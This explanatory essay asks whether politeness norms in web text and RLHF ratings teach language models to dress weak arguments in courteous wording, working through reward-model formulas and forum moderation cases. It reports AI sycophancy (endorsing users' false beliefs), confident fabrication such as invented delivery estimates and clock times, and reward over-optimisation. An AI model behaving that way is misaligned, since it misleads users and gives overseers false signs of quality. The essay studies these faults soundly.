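# Whether politeness norms in training data teach language models to launder bad arguments

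## What the claim says and where tone enters training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write in two broad phases. They first learn to predict text, much of it from the web, where moderators and users who vote on posts have often removed the rudest ones. Developers then adjust the models using example answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. Some critics suspect that if both phases favour courteous prose, a model may learn to put a weak or harmful argument so politely and smoothly that readers miss what is wrong with it.

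A post of a kind common on health forums shows what the worry is about:

> My aunt took turmeric capsules for a month and her knee pain went away. That proves they work. Doctors who say otherwise are idiots.

The evidence is one person, and knee pain comes and goes by itself. A moderator who only wanted a civil post might settle for this:

> I have a lot of respect for doctors, and I understand why some are cautious. Still, my aunt took turmeric capsules for a month and her knee pain went away, which proves they work.

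The insult is gone and the bad inference is exactly where it was. Another rewrite keeps the courtesy and mends the reasoning:

> I respect doctors' caution here. My aunt's knee pain went away in the month she took turmeric capsules, but that could be chance, so it doesn't prove much. Does anyone know of a trial that compared them with a placebo?

Laundering an argument means rewording it so that it seems sounder while its faults remain. This differs from repairing it, which means changing the claims or reasons to make the argument better. A rewrite therefore counts as laundering only if it misleads a reader. If nobody finds the courteous turmeric post more convincing than the rude one, the rewrite has only made it more pleasant.

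Tone and content are sometimes hard to separate. If the courteous post had ended "so they may help some people", the word "may" would have made it more polite but also weakened the claim, and a weaker claim needs less evidence. Removing an insult can also change the argument. If the rude post had accused doctors of taking bribes, deleting the accusation would have removed a reason, though a bad one. Anyone measuring laundering has to check that the rewrite did not change the claims or reasons.

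### Politeness and its neighbours

Politeness here means wording that protects the listener's feelings and standing. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person tries to keep up in front of others. People want approval (positive face), which thanks and praise offer, and freedom to decide for themselves (negative face), which hedges and indirect suggestions respect.

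A civility norm is a community's rule about how people may address each other, which moderators or votes enforce. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) lists civility separately from clarity and credibility, and defines it to include treating other participants as equals and acknowledging "the value of opposing claims". Following such a norm can therefore change an argument's content as well as its wording.

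Warmth is friendliness towards the reader, confidence is how certain a text sounds, and fluency is how easily it reads. Researchers can vary some of these separately. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of whether scoring models can adapt to different users' values and tastes, treats confidence, warmth and length as three dimensions and includes politeness in warmth. It checked the confidence dimension by measuring the rate of hedging words, which was 0.069 in answers meant to sound unsure and 0.003 in those meant to sound sure.

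Politeness and confidence can conflict, because a hedge makes a sentence more polite but less certain. This is a difficulty for the most forceful version of the worry, DeVilling's *The Polite Liar* (2025). The essay argues that training on human ratings produces a system that fabricates courteously, because raters like polished, complete answers and mark down "I don't know". In one example, a chatbot gives a delivery estimate for a parcel without access to any shipping data. But a rater who punishes hedging rewards confidence at the expense of one of the main tools of politeness. In DeVilling's account, politeness enters mostly through the dislike of rudeness and refusals, which keeps the model cooperative when it has nothing to offer. The essay reasons from examples and other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own, so it is better read as a hypothesis.

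Laundering differs from two better-known faults of language models, sycophancy and hallucination. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as excessive or uncritical validation of what a user asserts or feels. Hallucination is output with no basis in reality or in the available data. Du and colleagues point out that a sycophantic answer may be perfectly accurate; it is sycophantic because it aims to please the user. In the turmeric case, a chatbot that congratulates the niece on her reasoning is sycophantic, and one that invents a clinical trial is hallucinating. A chatbot that turns her anecdote into a gracious leaflet for strangers may do neither and still launder the argument.

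However, measures of sycophancy mix wording with content. Cheng and colleagues score five behaviours as sycophantic. Two concern wording (emotional validation and indirect language), and three concern content (endorsing the user's conduct, suggesting only mild action, and accepting the user's premises). *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) began with nine possible facets, including both hedging and uncritical evaluation. A model can therefore get a good part of its sycophancy score from polite wording alone, so the score is weak evidence of laundering until someone separates wording from content.

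### From web text to AI judges

Tone can enter at every stage of training, starting with the collection of text. Forum moderators delete abuse, users downvote it, and developers may then run toxicity filters, which are classifiers or word lists that remove rude or hateful passages. These steps affect which arguments a model is trained on and what text surrounds them. A chatbot's manner, though, mostly comes from later stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model trained only on the collected text answers George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated scraps of web text, while a model that has gone through the later stages gives a tidy two-sentence answer.

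Those later stages usually begin with example answers, written by people or, as is now common, by a stronger model. The model learns to reproduce them word by word, so it copies their tone directly. This alone may change more than tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on warm conversations, without any ratings, made five models affirm users' false beliefs about 40% more.

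Preference data, which come next, record which of two answers a rater preferred. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct. It only has to be better than the alternative, perhaps because it is clearer or safer, and both may be wrong. The textbook's example of style shows how hard it is to change the tone of an answer without changing its substance. A user is panicking about a presentation. The blunt reply tells them to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply calls the panic normal, then suggests a single run-through and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. A rater who picks the warm reply may like the sympathy or may find the advice more useful.

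A reward model then learns from many such choices to score any answer, and it can pick up small habits of phrasing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) compared sentences containing a "rather than" clause with the same sentences without it, and all four reward models tested scored the full sentence higher. When the paper compared the clause with a control, using sentences from 2019 conference papers, the preference was clear in only two of the four. The phrasing has nothing to do with courtesy, but the result shows that a reward for style can depend on small details.

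In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole sequence from preference data onwards is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. RLHF can amplify small preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which a slight tilt towards long answers in the preference data became much stronger after RLHF. Developers usually limit this effect with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. Lambert still regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable with a learned reward, meaning that the score keeps rising while real quality falls, and gives verbose, confident-sounding answers as an example.

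AI judges, language models that compare or grade answers in place of people, can also supply the preferences. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI ratings are less noisy than human ratings but more biased, so a judge that favours a courteous tone is likely to do so consistently. Developers can have judges assess substance directly. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method has a model compare answers against written principles, which can include truthfulness. Other developers use rubrics, which are checklists for a particular request. One rubric that Lambert reprints, for a museum exhibit, requires exactly five artefacts and also includes engaging language as a criterion. When training combines such a list into a single reward, points for manner can offset points lost on content.

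For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use programs to check answers and assign rewards, so a charming wrong answer gets no reward. This is one reason to doubt DeVilling's statement that truth carries no weight in the training signal. The worry about laundering applies mainly to advice, politics, ethics and everyday health claims, where no program can check the argument.

### Why one score cannot separate tone from substance

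Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The formula depends only on the gap between the scores and includes no information about what caused it.

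Suppose raters see the repaired, courteous turmeric post next to the rude original and prefer the repaired one 88% of the time. To match that rate, the reward model must score the repaired post two points higher, and those points can come from several differences between the posts. The table shows three ways to divide the points and what each predicts for a pair the raters never saw, the laundered post and a rude post with sound reasoning.

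| Points for courtesy | Points for sound reasoning | Repaired and courteous beats faulty and rude | Faulty and courteous beats sound and rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three fit the data equally well but disagree completely about laundering. More pairs of the same kind would not help, because courtesy and sound reasoning appear together in each one. The ratings therefore cannot show which of the two led to the preference, a problem called the style-substance confound. To separate them, raters could compare the rude original with the laundered version, which differ only in courtesy, and the laundered version with the repaired one, which differ only in reasoning.

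Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a general problem of cause and effect, and give formal tone and professional topics as an example of features that usually occur together. Their experiment used truthfulness and instruction-following instead, with data from a public set of graded answers. They simulated a rater whose reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained reward models on data with different correlations between the two. With a correlation of 0.9, the reward models correctly predicted 67.6% of choices in new data of the same kind, but only 57.8% in data where truthful answers tended not to follow instructions. Random guessing would get 50%. With no correlation in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%, so about half of the gap at 0.9 was present even without the correlation.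 The correlation in the full data set is 0.63, which is well within the range where the problem occurs. The experiment did not test whether courtesy and sound reasoning are as closely correlated.

### Three claims and the case against them

The suspicion about politeness contains three claims, and each could be true without the next.

1. Training rewards tone apart from substance. When two answers make the same claims for the same reasons, the more courteous one earns the higher reward, and the model moves towards it.
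2. This makes weak arguments look better. Readers accept more of the trained model's bad arguments although the arguments have not improved.
3. Civility norms in particular are the cause. The effect comes from rules and ratings that favour courtesy, and would shrink without them.

If a model became uniformly polite but readers learned to discount its politeness, only the claim about rewards would hold. Readers might instead be misled because hurried raters reward any answer that looks competent, including a blunt and overconfident one. The remedy depends on the cause. If civility norms are to blame, developers should look at their filters and rating instructions. If raters simply miss errors, a rating scheme that ignores politeness would change little, and the money would be better spent on checking facts. The cleanest test of the claim about civility would be to train two models on the same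 arguments, with one copy rewritten to change only its politeness.

Courtesy plausibly does more good than harm. Civil text may be better reasoned on average, at least because a writer who has to acknowledge an opposing claim must first work out what it is. If so, a reward model that relied on courtesy would usually pick the better argument, and would go wrong only when the more courteous argument was the worse one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's figures are consistent with this, since accuracy barely fell as long as the new data resembled the old.

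Courtesy may also help readers weigh what they read. Few doctors will consider evidence about turmeric from someone who has just insulted them. Lambert objects to the phrase "just style" on related grounds, arguing that the way information is presented is closely tied to what it is and how people learn it. Cheng and colleagues cite communication research in which people were more likely to take advice when it was polite. Both sides can use this finding, since people may also be more likely to take bad advice when it is polite. Defenders of courtesy need to show that it helps sound arguments more than unsound ones. If it helps both equally, readers are more persuaded but no better at telling them apart.

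## When a reward for tone would change arguments, in theory

RLHF penalises a model for drifting from its starting point. With an idealised version of that penalty, we can use the starting model and the reward to calculate which answers training will make more common. The calculation can show when a preference for courtesy among raters would produce more weak arguments and when it would only make the existing ones more polite, but it doesn't measure how strong that preference is.

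### What the drift penalty implies

Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to a prompt, π(y) for the probability after training, and r(y) for the reward. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the model moves away from its start. The number β sets the price of moving, so a small β means strong pressure towards high-scoring answers. The best policy is

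π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting answers to individual users, includes a derivation, and its main idea is short. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the formula.

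*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this result by treating the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. It also explains that developers need the penalty because, without it, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer, even if others are nearly as good. Training with the penalty re-weights what the model already had some chance of writing, so an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however well it would score.

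### Four answers about turmeric

Suppose a user asks whether an aunt's recovery shows that turmeric works. The answer may be sound or weak in its reasoning, and courteous or blunt in its tone. Let β be 1, with 1 point for courtesy and only 0.3 for soundness, because raters miss most faults. The table shows how the shares of the four kinds of answer change from two invented starting points. In the even start, all four are equally common. In the skewed start, sound answers are mostly blunt and weak ones mostly courteous. Percentages are rounded.

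| Answer | Reward | exp(reward) | Even start | Skewed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, courteous | 1.3 | 3.67 | 25% → 42% | 10% → 18% |
| Weak, courteous | 1.0 | 2.72 | 25% → 31% | 40% → 52% |
| Sound, blunt | 0.3 | 1.35 | 25% → 15% | 40% → 26% |
| Weak, blunt | 0.0 | 1.00 | 25% → 11% | 10% → 5% |
| All weak answers | | | 50% → 43% | 50% → 57% |

Training from the even start makes weak answers rarer but raises the share of them that are courteous from 50% to 73%. Training from the skewed start makes weak answers more common and raises that share from 80% to 92%.

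Without the reward for tone, the 0.3 for soundness lowers the share of weak answers to 43% from either start. The point for courtesy therefore doesn't change that share in the even start, but in the skewed start it turns a fall of seven percentage points into a rise of seven. With both rewards and the opposite skew, where sound answers are mostly courteous and weak ones mostly blunt, the share falls to 30%. Defenders of courtesy can fairly say that in this case a reward for tone improves the arguments.

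A reward for tone therefore makes weak arguments more courteous regardless of how the model starts out. For any given weak argument, the odds of courteous over blunt wording grow by a factor of 2.7. But weak arguments become more common only if courtesy is already more common among them than among sound ones, by enough to outweigh any reward for soundness. With these rewards, that gap must exceed roughly 30 percentage points.

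Such a link has a plausible cause on some questions. The sound answer is that her aunt's recovery proves very little, which the niece may not want to hear, while a weak answer can simply agree with her. Psychologists have modelled polite speakers as trading off informing a listener against sparing their feelings. A question about how to store turmeric involves no such conflict, so the skew probably varies a great deal between kinds of question.

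Stronger pressure doesn't always produce more weak answers. In the skewed start, their share reaches 60% when β is 0.5, then falls to 47% at 0.2 and 17% at 0.1. Soundness adds little to the reward, but it is enough to give courteous, sound answers the highest score, and under enough pressure they crowd out everything else. This happens only if the starting model can already write such answers. If the 10% of sound, courteous answers were blunt instead, the same pressure at β = 0.1 would push the weak share above 99%.

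Repeated training increases the pressure from the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers training in rounds that each measure drift from the previous round's model. In theory, k such rounds act like one round at β/k, so ten rounds at β = 1 correspond to a single round at 0.1. In the paper's experiments, this held for the reward model's scores, but true quality was significantly higher after the repeated rounds than after one run with a low β. The formula describes only the end point of training, and the steps taken to reach it evidently affect quality too.

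There are other reasons to trust the direction of these results more than their size. Common training algorithms only approximate the formula. The formula also solves each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so a habit that is rewarded on one question can spread to others. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework meant to measure directly which parts of training make a trait more common. Such a framework could in principle be applied to courtesy or weak reasoning.

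### From agreement to tone

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula to explain why models often agree with users more after RLHF. They count an answer as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the user has signalled. This definition is narrower than those that include warmth or indirect wording. Their account connects raters' choices to the reward, and the reward to the model's behaviour.

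Start with the reward. For any yes-or-no trait, let p be the share of starting answers that have it. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the trait, and M₀ the average among answers without it. Training changes the share by

p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)/Z.

The trait spreads if M₁ is larger than M₀. In the skewed turmeric example, weak answers gain because their average is 2.37, against 1.81 for sound ones. When the pressure is low, comparing plain average rewards is enough, and here they are 0.8 for weak answers and 0.5 for sound ones. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident in its facts whatever the user believes should show almost no drift.

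The reward gap comes from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If raters choose the agreeing answer in a pair with probability P, the log-odds of that choice are log(P/(1 − P)). If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the gap between the average rewards equals the average of these log-odds across pairs. This equality can fail when the formula fits badly, but Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward still favours agreement if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the error of the fit.

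For weak arguments, averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose raters compare courteous, weak answers with sound ones that all score alike. In nine pairs out of ten, the fault is subtle and raters pick the weak answer 60% of the time. In the tenth, the fault is glaring and they pick it 1% of the time. The weak answers win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds are about −0.1 because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Training under very weak pressure would therefore make weak answers slightly rarer.

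At β = 1 the result reverses. If half the starting answers are weak, the weak share rises to about 57%. Training removes nearly all the answers with glaring faults, but the share with subtle faults grows by more than that. Raters who reliably catch blunders but miss subtle errors could therefore produce a model whose weak arguments are harder to spot, even though no one rewarded weakness itself.

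Shapira and colleagues tested their account on general-knowledge questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others. A publicly released RLHF version of that model also agreed with users more often than the version without RLHF.

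The same mathematics applies to tone, since the trait can be courtesy, weak reasoning or both together. If raters like courtesy, courteous answers have a higher average reward and courtesy becomes more common. Rewarding agreement with a false belief directly rewards a mistake. Because courtesy is not itself a mistake, rewarding it increases weak reasoning only if the two are linked, as in the skewed start.

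The experimental evidence applies less well, because the agreeing and correcting answers also differed in manner. The researchers produced them by giving the model opposite instructions, one to support the user's view without admitting that it could be wrong, the other to put accuracy first. When the question is whether muscle turns into fat, the agreeing answer begins "Yes, you're basically right", and the correcting one begins "Actually, the correct answer is No". As Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, the reward models may partly have preferred the encouraging style or the lack of hedging, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment.

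If false answers scored higher because of their pleasant style, the experiment would be an example of the skewed start. It would provide little evidence about tone if agreement explained the scores instead. Scoring warm corrections and curt agreements alongside the original answers would distinguish the two explanations.

Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty that stops a trait from spreading, which is β log(M₁/M₀) whenever that is positive. In the skewed turmeric example, the penalty is 0.27 points for every weak answer, which holds the weak share at 50%. To apply it, a developer needs a way to detect the trait. For agreement, Shapira and colleagues suggest an AI judge or a classifier, but they warn that even agreement is often implicit and that training may exploit the detector's errors. A detector for weak reasoning would be harder to build because it would have to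 catch faults that raters missed. Courtesy is probably easier to detect, and cancelling its reward would reduce the weak share to 43%. But this would do harm on questions where courteous answers are usually the sound ones.

### Does truth have any pull on the reward?

DeVilling's essay *The Polite Liar* goes further and claims that in a system trained on ratings "truth carries no gradient". By this DeVilling means that nothing in the reward pushes the model towards true statements. The argument is based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter cares only whether a statement makes the desired impression, not whether it is true, so bullshit may happen to be correct.

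Frankfurt's concept of bullshit concerns a speaker's attitude, and it is not obvious that a language model has attitudes. DeVilling avoids the problem by attributing the indifference to truth to the training instead. In DeVilling's essay, an assertion counts as bullshit if its force depends on how it impresses an audience and not on evidence. DeVilling argues that RLHF fits this description because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone. In one example, a chatbot with no access to a clock gives the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM. When the user asks whether it is sure, the chatbot apologises and admits that it could not have known.

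The essay also draws on the maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation:

- Quantity: give neither too little information nor too much.
- Quality: say only what you believe and have adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear and orderly.

According to DeVilling, training on ratings distorts all four maxims, so that models write too much, prefer fluency to evidence, tell users what pleases them and hide uncertainty to keep the text readable. A simpler explanation for much the same result is that raters can judge length, relevance and clarity from the answer itself, but often have to look elsewhere to check whether a claim has evidence behind it. Even raters who sincerely wanted all four maxims followed would enforce Quality less well than the others.

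If raters mark down any errors at all, true answers earn more on average, other things being equal, and training moves towards them, so the claim that truth has no pull is wrong if taken literally. DeVilling's own description of raters allows for this, since it says they often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. The word "slightly" would be unnecessary if the size of the error made no difference. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues found that answers correcting a false belief scored higher on most of their prompts, and that choosing the highest-scoring answers on those prompts made the model agree with false beliefs less often. Style may also have affected those scores, and the questions were mostly factual ones, where raters have a better chance of spotting an error than they would in an argument about ethics or politics.

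The claim holds in a more modest form, in which truth affects the reward only through what raters notice. When raters cannot tell a sound answer from a faulty one, the two get the same reward, and the formula does not change their relative frequency. If soundness added no reward in the turmeric example, the weak share would stay at 50% from the even start and rise to 64% from the skewed one. DeVilling's argument therefore requires both indifference to truth and some attractive quality that false answers have more often than true ones. Other researchers have tested the combined effect by measuring bullshit before and after RLHF.

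The essay's best examples have such a quality. A chatbot that cannot see a clock or a shipping database can give a complete answer only by inventing one. If raters prefer complete answers, invented answers have an advantage that comes from the question itself. But "I'm sorry, I can't check the time from here" is courteous, so the attractive quality in these cases is completeness or confidence. Courtesy would have a similar effect only where the honest answer is itself unwelcome, as it is for the niece.

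As a remedy, DeVilling proposes rewarding answers whose confidence matches their evidence. DeVilling defines a ratio, Φ, of how confidently an answer asserts something to how well evidence supports it. The goal is a value near 1, and a much higher value marks overreach. This differs from calibration, which in DeVilling's account only requires a model's internal probabilities to match how often it is right. A model could be 70% sure of each of 50 answers, get 35 right and still state all 50 as plain fact, so a reader can't tell which to doubt.

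In the skewed turmeric example, a better reward for evidence would have to raise the value of soundness from 0.3 to about 0.57 just to stop weak answers from spreading. DeVilling concedes that measuring evidential support is still an unsolved problem. Measuring confidence is more practical, and the method suggested in the essay is to look for hedges and other signs of uncertainty. Since hedges are also a form of politeness, a model trained this way would probably sound more courteous when it had little evidence, which would make its courtesy a useful warning to the reader.

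## What civility rules and toxicity filters leave in training text

Rewarding a polite tone in RLHF makes weak arguments more common only if the model's polite writing already tends to be worse reasoned than its rude writing before RLHF. The model could learn this pattern from its training text if the rude text that forums and filters remove is better reasoned than the polite text they keep.

### Polite persistence on Wikipedia

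Wikipedia editors use the term "civil POV pusher" for someone who promotes a slanted point of view (POV) without breaking the rules on civility. *Civil POV pushing*, a 2008 draft essay by Raul654 with suggestions from other editors, lists creationism, alternative medicine and global warming among the affected topics.

Raul654's essay traces the problem to what Wikipedia's arbitration committee will judge. The committee, which rules on disputes that editors cannot settle themselves, judges conduct and avoids content because its members are not experts on the subjects in dispute. An insult is easy to prove because it appears in a single edit. But suppose an editor politely asks every month whether the turmeric article could cite a study from a supplement maker's own journal. No single request breaks a rule, and only someone who knows the field can tell that the journal is not a real scientific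 one. The essay warns about such in-house journals, along with promotional websites and self-published sources.

Meanwhile, the editors who know the field get worn down. Some lose their tempers and the committee sanctions them for incivility, while others drop the topic or leave Wikipedia, so the polite advocate outlasts them. If this happened often, the pages where editors discuss articles would fill with polite bad arguments and have fewer and fewer good replies. That is the skewed start from the turmeric example. However, the essay is a complaint by people on one side of these disputes. It gives no count of cases and doesn't show that the fringe claims ended up in the articles.

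The essay's suggested remedies also show how the label could hurt an honest dissenter. One would warn and eventually block editors who keep raising a settled issue, especially if they bring no new information. Another would automatically restrict accounts that make more than 10% of the edits to an article. Both rules would affect a retired rheumatologist who edits only the arthritis pages and thinks the consensus is wrong. The essay says that civility leaves room for disagreement and asks administrators to take care with new accounts, but it also suggests less leniency towards accounts that stick to a single subject. Someone would still have to judge the content of the edits to distinguish the rheumatologist from a turmeric enthusiast.

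### Whether courtesy hides criticism

On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, users have argued for years about whether courtesy gets in the way of finding errors. In *Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue*, Zack M. Davis (2023) argues that politeness is largely a way of concealing information that somebody wants hidden. One of Davis's examples comes from the physicist Richard Feynman's memoir of the atomic bomb project. Niels Bohr, who was far more eminent, asked to talk to the young Feynman before meeting the senior scientists, because only Feynman would tell Bohr that an idea was crazy. Davis claims only that people who care mostly about accuracy will often end up being rude, and doesn't recommend rudeness as a way of life.

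A reviewer on the site replied that this works for courtesies that hide information but not for courtesy in general. Screwtape goes further in *Lack of social grace is a lack of skill* (2025), arguing that speakers can often be more gracious without being less honest. "There's a car coming" contains the same warning as "Hey moron there's a car coming". One commenter replied that in an emergency the best warning is to shout "CAR". Others said that social grace takes effort to learn, and that people who practise it may become reluctant to lose popularity by telling unwelcome truths.

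An experiment with AI agents suggests that both sides are right about different kinds of politeness. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) had language models play a game in which villagers try to identify hidden wolves, and rewrote what they said to each other. Rewriting accusations as hints preserved only 8% of the meaning. An accusation that a player was a wolf protecting a partner became "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." Friendly wording that kept the accusation made no consistent difference compared with blunt wording and had no detectable effect on whom the agents voted against. This comparison excluded hedged politeness because hedges also change how strongly a speaker commits to a claim. People may respond differently from language models, but the text itself shows that the hints lost meaning.

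In 2025, LessWrong's head administrator, Oliver Habryka, banned Said Achmiz, a persistent critic, for three years. His post *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* describes two ways a forum can fail. In the "sneer attractor", people tear others down without saying what is wrong. In the "LinkedIn attractor", they protect each other's reputations and never say anything critical. Habryka credits Achmiz's comments with keeping LessWrong away from the LinkedIn attractor but thinks they pushed it towards the sneer attractor.

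The complaint was mainly about Achmiz's questions, not rude words. According to Habryka, the questions could be read as either curiosity or accusation, so authors felt they had to answer but could not object to the accusation. Habryka guesses that a satisfactory answer to a critical comment takes about five times as long to write as the comment. Authors who face many such questions may stop posting, whatever the quality of their work.

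In *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026), Davis replies that a forum can only force people to get their arguments together if commenters point out errors, including small ones. Davis notes that none of the complaints Habryka reports is that the critics were wrong. Readers can downvote pointless questions, and authors could already ban individual commenters from their own posts. Davis also checked the evidence that Achmiz had driven authors away. Five writers had complained publicly, although two of them thought a site-wide ban unnecessary. Habryka had named two others as discouraged, but one had no direct opinion of Achmiz, and the other had written that their view had turned positive.

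On both Wikipedia and LessWrong, moderators were dealing with people whose wording was acceptable but whose effect on the discussion the moderators considered harmful. A rule about tone would not have helped in either case. The two sides on LessWrong disagree about whether the site loses more from missing corrections when critics leave or from missing posts when authors leave, and neither side has measured these losses.

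Where criticism appears also matters for training text. LessWrong's *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* announced that authors with enough karma, the points users earn from votes, could delete comments on their posts and ban commenters. One user objected that this would tempt authors to silence "their harshest or most effective critics". A moderator answered that banned critics could still write posts of their own. Readers who follow the dispute may find both the original post and the criticism. But a model trained on the original page gets the claim without the objection, which may appear elsewhere in its training data or not at all.

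### What askers reward and what other readers reward

On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the person who asked a question can accept one answer as the best, and other readers can vote on the same answers. Lee, Rui and Whinston (2019), in *Is Best Answer Really the Best Answer?*, compared these two judgements to look for a "politeness bias" in 770,414 answers to 422,980 questions.

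They measured impoliteness by counting small turns of phrase instead of insults. Texas McCombs' *Don't Be Rude*, an article from Whinston's business school, lists five:

- "why" and "how", which may imply doubt
- negations such as "can't"
- sentences that start with "you"
- familiar titles such as "dude"
- "you can", which may sound like advice.

*A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (2013), an analysis of online requests, independently supports one of these. It found that "you" at the start of a sentence is impolite, while "could you" is polite and indirect. But "how" also appears in many helpful explanations, so the count is a noisy measure.

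For every 10% increase in impoliteness, an asker was 8% less likely to accept the answer, after controlling for the answer's votes, its length, whether it contained code and the answerer's reputation score. The penalty shrank as the answerer's reputation rose. If the logarithm in the paper's formula is the natural one, the appendix's estimates for all users put the penalty at zero for a reputation of about 11,000. The effect also varied widely, and the same estimates imply that for an answerer with almost no reputation, the asker leaned towards the less polite answer in about a quarter of cases.

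Impoliteness had no statistically clear effect on other readers' votes, although one of the pronoun measures in the same model was associated with fewer votes. Whinston's explanation is that onlookers do not take a curt answer personally because it isn't addressed to them.

However, the asker's taste may still affect the vote count indirectly. Accepted answers received nearly twice as many votes as otherwise comparable ones, surely in part because they were better, but readers may also follow the asker's choice. The analysis of votes holds acceptance constant, so it would miss any effect courtesy has on votes through acceptance. UT Austin's *Civility Still Matters to Some in Cyberspace* (2019) reports that the researchers wanted sites to replace the label "best answer" with something like "asker-accepted answer", which would give readers less reason to follow the asker's choice.

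This is good evidence that askers reward courtesy beyond what other readers find useful. It is weaker evidence that they accept worse answers, because votes are the only check on quality and voters make mistakes. Many Stack Exchange answers also concern code, which the asker can test, whereas a mistake in advice about a diet or a lawsuit may not become apparent for years.

Lee and colleagues then ran a randomised experiment, which supported the same conclusion. They wrote a polite and an impolite answer to each of ten questions about Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The two answers in each pair are similar but not identical in substance. For a question about whether earnings are taxable, the polite answer includes "You may have to treat your MTurk earning as your taxable income", while the impolite one begins "Most definitely, unless you want to take the risk of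 tax evasion." Another polite answer opens with "This might be wrong but I believe". The experiment therefore varied confidence along with politeness. People preferred the more hedged answers, which goes against DeVilling's assumption that raters punish hedging, at least when the alternative is an insult.

In *Please, Thank You, and the Impact of Online Politeness*, an article from Lee's university, UConn, Lee says that companies can still satisfy customers with a "not-so-perfect response" if they stay polite. Whinston suggests that forums offer a politeness check, like a grammar check, that would propose a friendlier rewrite. Such a tool would help a correct but brusque expert be heard, but it would also launder wrong answers by making askers more likely to accept them.

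### How forum votes become preference data

Developers have turned forum votes directly into preference data. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs replies to the same Reddit post and labels the one with more net votes as preferred, but only if it was posted later, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes. A widely used Stack Exchange dataset scores each answer by the logarithm of its votes, so doubling the votes adds about one point. Acceptance by the asker adds another point, so an accepted answer with three votes ties with an unaccepted one with seven.

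The bonus point for an accepted answer lets the asker's politeness bias into the data. The effect is modest, because acceptance also reflects whether the answer worked, and many votes will outweigh the bonus. If Lee and colleagues are right that readers ignore tone, a dataset built only from readers' votes should inherit less of the bias. Someone who rates a chatbot's reply to their own question is in the asker's position, while paid raters, who usually judge replies to other people's questions, are closer to the readers.

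A vote, like a rater's choice, doesn't record the reason for it, and forum readers also upvote comments for being funny or on their side. On ChangeMyView, one of the forums in the Stanford dataset, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can mark the replies that changed their minds, but the dataset uses votes from all readers, most of whom had not asked to be persuaded.

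Votes may also come from very few people. Habryka reports that on LessWrong the number of voters falls with each reply, and that by about the third level nearly all the votes in the disputed threads came from moderators and a handful of very active users with extra voting power. A dataset that uses such scores would treat a small group's judgment as the community's preference. The error would be worst in long arguments, where a flawed premise often comes to light only after several exchanges.

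### How toxicity filters choose what to remove

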